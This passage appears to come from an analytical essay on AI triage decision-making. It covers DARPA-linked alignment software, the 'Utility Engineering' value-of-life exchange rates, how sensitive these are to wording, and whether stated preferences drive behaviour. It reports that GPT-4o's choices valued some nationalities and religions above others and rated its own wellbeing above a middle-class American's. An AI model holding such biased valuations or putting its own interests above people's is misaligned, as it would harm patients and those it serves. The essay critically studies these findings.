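| Falcon 7B | 60.6%, 39.4% | 58.3%, 38.6% | 46.5%, 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5%, 45.5% | 73.0%, 64.2% | 80.5%, 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9%, 45.1% | 68.9%, 54.8% | 75.0%, 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4%, 50.6% | 79.6%, 76.1% | 83.0%, 86.4% |

When no definition was given, the researchers compared the same answers with both targets, so the two figures add up to 100%. The definition made a large difference for every model except Falcon.

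The weighted vote takes five answers from a model told to aim high on an attribute such as fairness and five from one told to aim low, then counts the second five as votes against. Suppose three of the high answers are patient X and two are Y, while four of the low answers are X and one is Y. X scores 3 − 4 = −1 and Y scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the software picks Y for the high target, although most of the high answers were X. Subtracting votes works well when one choice is high and the other low, as in these scenarios. On a real battlefield, someone high in fairness and someone low in it might well agree, and the subtraction would hide their agreement.

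The scenario writers also meant the labels to be obvious from the definitions. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can apply a definition, which is much easier than predicting what a particular medic would do in a hard case. Each attribute counts equally in the average, so one protocol-focus scenario affects it seven times as much as one utilitarianism scenario. All four models date from 2023, so newer ones might do much better.

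*ALIGN* (2025) describes software for comparing such decision-makers. In one screenshot, a model must choose between treating a thief and treating the less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. With no priorities specified, the model treats the thief first because of his injuries. When the setting for moral desert is high, it treats the other person first because of his "moral merit". Leben would forbid the second choice, since the theft is a social fact. A medic high in both fairness and moral desert would face a conflict, because fairness as Hu and colleagues define it ignores past actions. Their scenarios test one attribute at a time, so they don't cover this conflict. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses the same kind of triage task but first has a model extract the patients and treatment conditions into a structured form.

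The programme's results are encouraging, but they come from the companies that did the work. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that its software matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase and earned higher trust ratings than baseline models. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, also lists a finding that alignment predicts trust. DARPA chose her company, CACI, to run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023).

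Measuring trust before handing over a decision is reasonable, but trust isn't evidence that the decision is right. A medic who favours members of his own unit might trust software that does the same. The second phase, which DARPA first planned around mass-casualty events, began in April 2025. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes an extension to cybersecurity.

### Exchange rates between lives

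Language models also give fairly consistent answers about whom to save when nobody specifies any priorities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such answers to build a value-of-life scale for each model, much as researchers fit scales to people's choices. Their method has four steps:

1. Show the model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries surviving an illness, and ask which it prefers. Repeat the question, usually ten times, and swap the order of the options.
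2. Give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best fit the answers.
3. For each group of people, fit a curve that relates utility to the number saved.
4. Find the numbers from two groups that have equal utility. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

In step 2, the probability of choosing X over Y is Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) ÷ √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages (μ) are 1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y, and both variances (σ²) are 0.5, the model should choose X 84% of the time. The curve in step 3 is U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number saved, a measures how much that number matters and b measures how much the group matters. Because N varies, the scale can give meaningful ratios, unlike the coefficients from the 2017 driving experiment.

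The choices of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. They also implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest gave circular rankings (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less than 1% of the time.

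But an exchange rate of ten to one can come from a weak preference. If two groups have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. With a difference of 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.2. The rate is higher in the second case because the number of people saved has much less effect on the model's choices, not because nationality has more.

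The curve would also be a poor guide to risky rescues. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to ranking gambles by their expected utility. A model that did this with the curve would rate an even chance of saving 1 or 100 people the same as saving 10 for certain, although the gamble saves 50.5 on average. The curve can't assign a value to a rescue that might save nobody, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

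Mazeika and colleagues propose changing such preferences by training a model on the choices of a citizens' assembly. In their test, language models played the citizens, six per question, each with a profile based on US census data. Training raised a smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can change a model's stated preferences, but the test did not measure whether real citizens would endorse the new ones.

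### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and a smaller version gave similar answers in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options and after long stretches of computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across these changes. But a strong correlation mainly shows that the models still rank good outcomes above bad ones, and an exchange rate could change a lot without lowering the correlation much.

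The models often picked the same letter, A or B, regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over both orders. Suppose a model picks A 90% of the time when X is listed first and 80% of the time when Y is listed first. It then chooses X 90% of the time in the first order and 20% in the second, which averages to 55%. Averaging made the fitted scales better at predicting other choices, which supports treating the pattern as indifference. But in this example, changing the order shifts how often the model chooses X by 70 percentage points, while its average preference for X is only 5 points above an even split.

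A more important problem is that the question asks which state of the world the model would prefer without saying that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and favour the more surprising one. In an informal rerun with the released code, the original wording gave an exchange rate of about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. Stating who would die under each option reduced this to 1.7, and the rate for Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4. One of the original researchers has said that letting models reason before they answer also brings the rates much closer to one. The order of the groups stayed the same in the rerun, so the rankings seem more reliable than the rates.

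How much wording matters also depends on the model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for hotel features. When the scenarios were rephrased, the amounts hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied more for GPT-4o, and varied so much for Llama 3.3 70B that some became negative. The study tested choices about hotels, not lives, but studies of how models weigh lives use a similar method, so checking how wording affects one model is weak evidence about another.

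*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated principles with their choices in reworded cases, including a choice between two treatment programmes described by how many people they save. Such cases are useful because a good rule may rank the options equally. If 300 people are ill, one programme might save 100 of them, picked at random, and the other might have a one-third chance of saving everybody. Both mean 200 expected deaths and give each person a one-third chance of survival. Neither maximin nor minimising expected deaths favours either programme, so neither rule would explain a choice that changes with the wording.

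### From an answer to a treatment decision

A model's preference between two sentences may not affect anything else it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the pairwise method, mostly with choices between saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

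The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of about 2.5 points around chance. The judges could recognise better work, since entries from models urged to do well won 76.8% of the time. Entries that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time.

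This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as incentives, but triage software can discriminate by putting one patient before another, without putting more effort into some patients than others. That task is closer to the original pairwise question than to writing an essay. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations did follow their measured preferences.

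None of these experiments recorded the order in which a working system treated patients. A hospital could test this by giving its software pairs of records that differ only in nationality or religion and comparing the results. If a ten-to-one rate determined the order of treatment, the software would put one Japanese patient ahead of nine Americans with the same injuries, and even a small trial would reveal this. The trial would have to use the hospital's own instructions, because instructions can change a model's results. Adding a short definition raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy on high targets from 49.4% to 79.6%.
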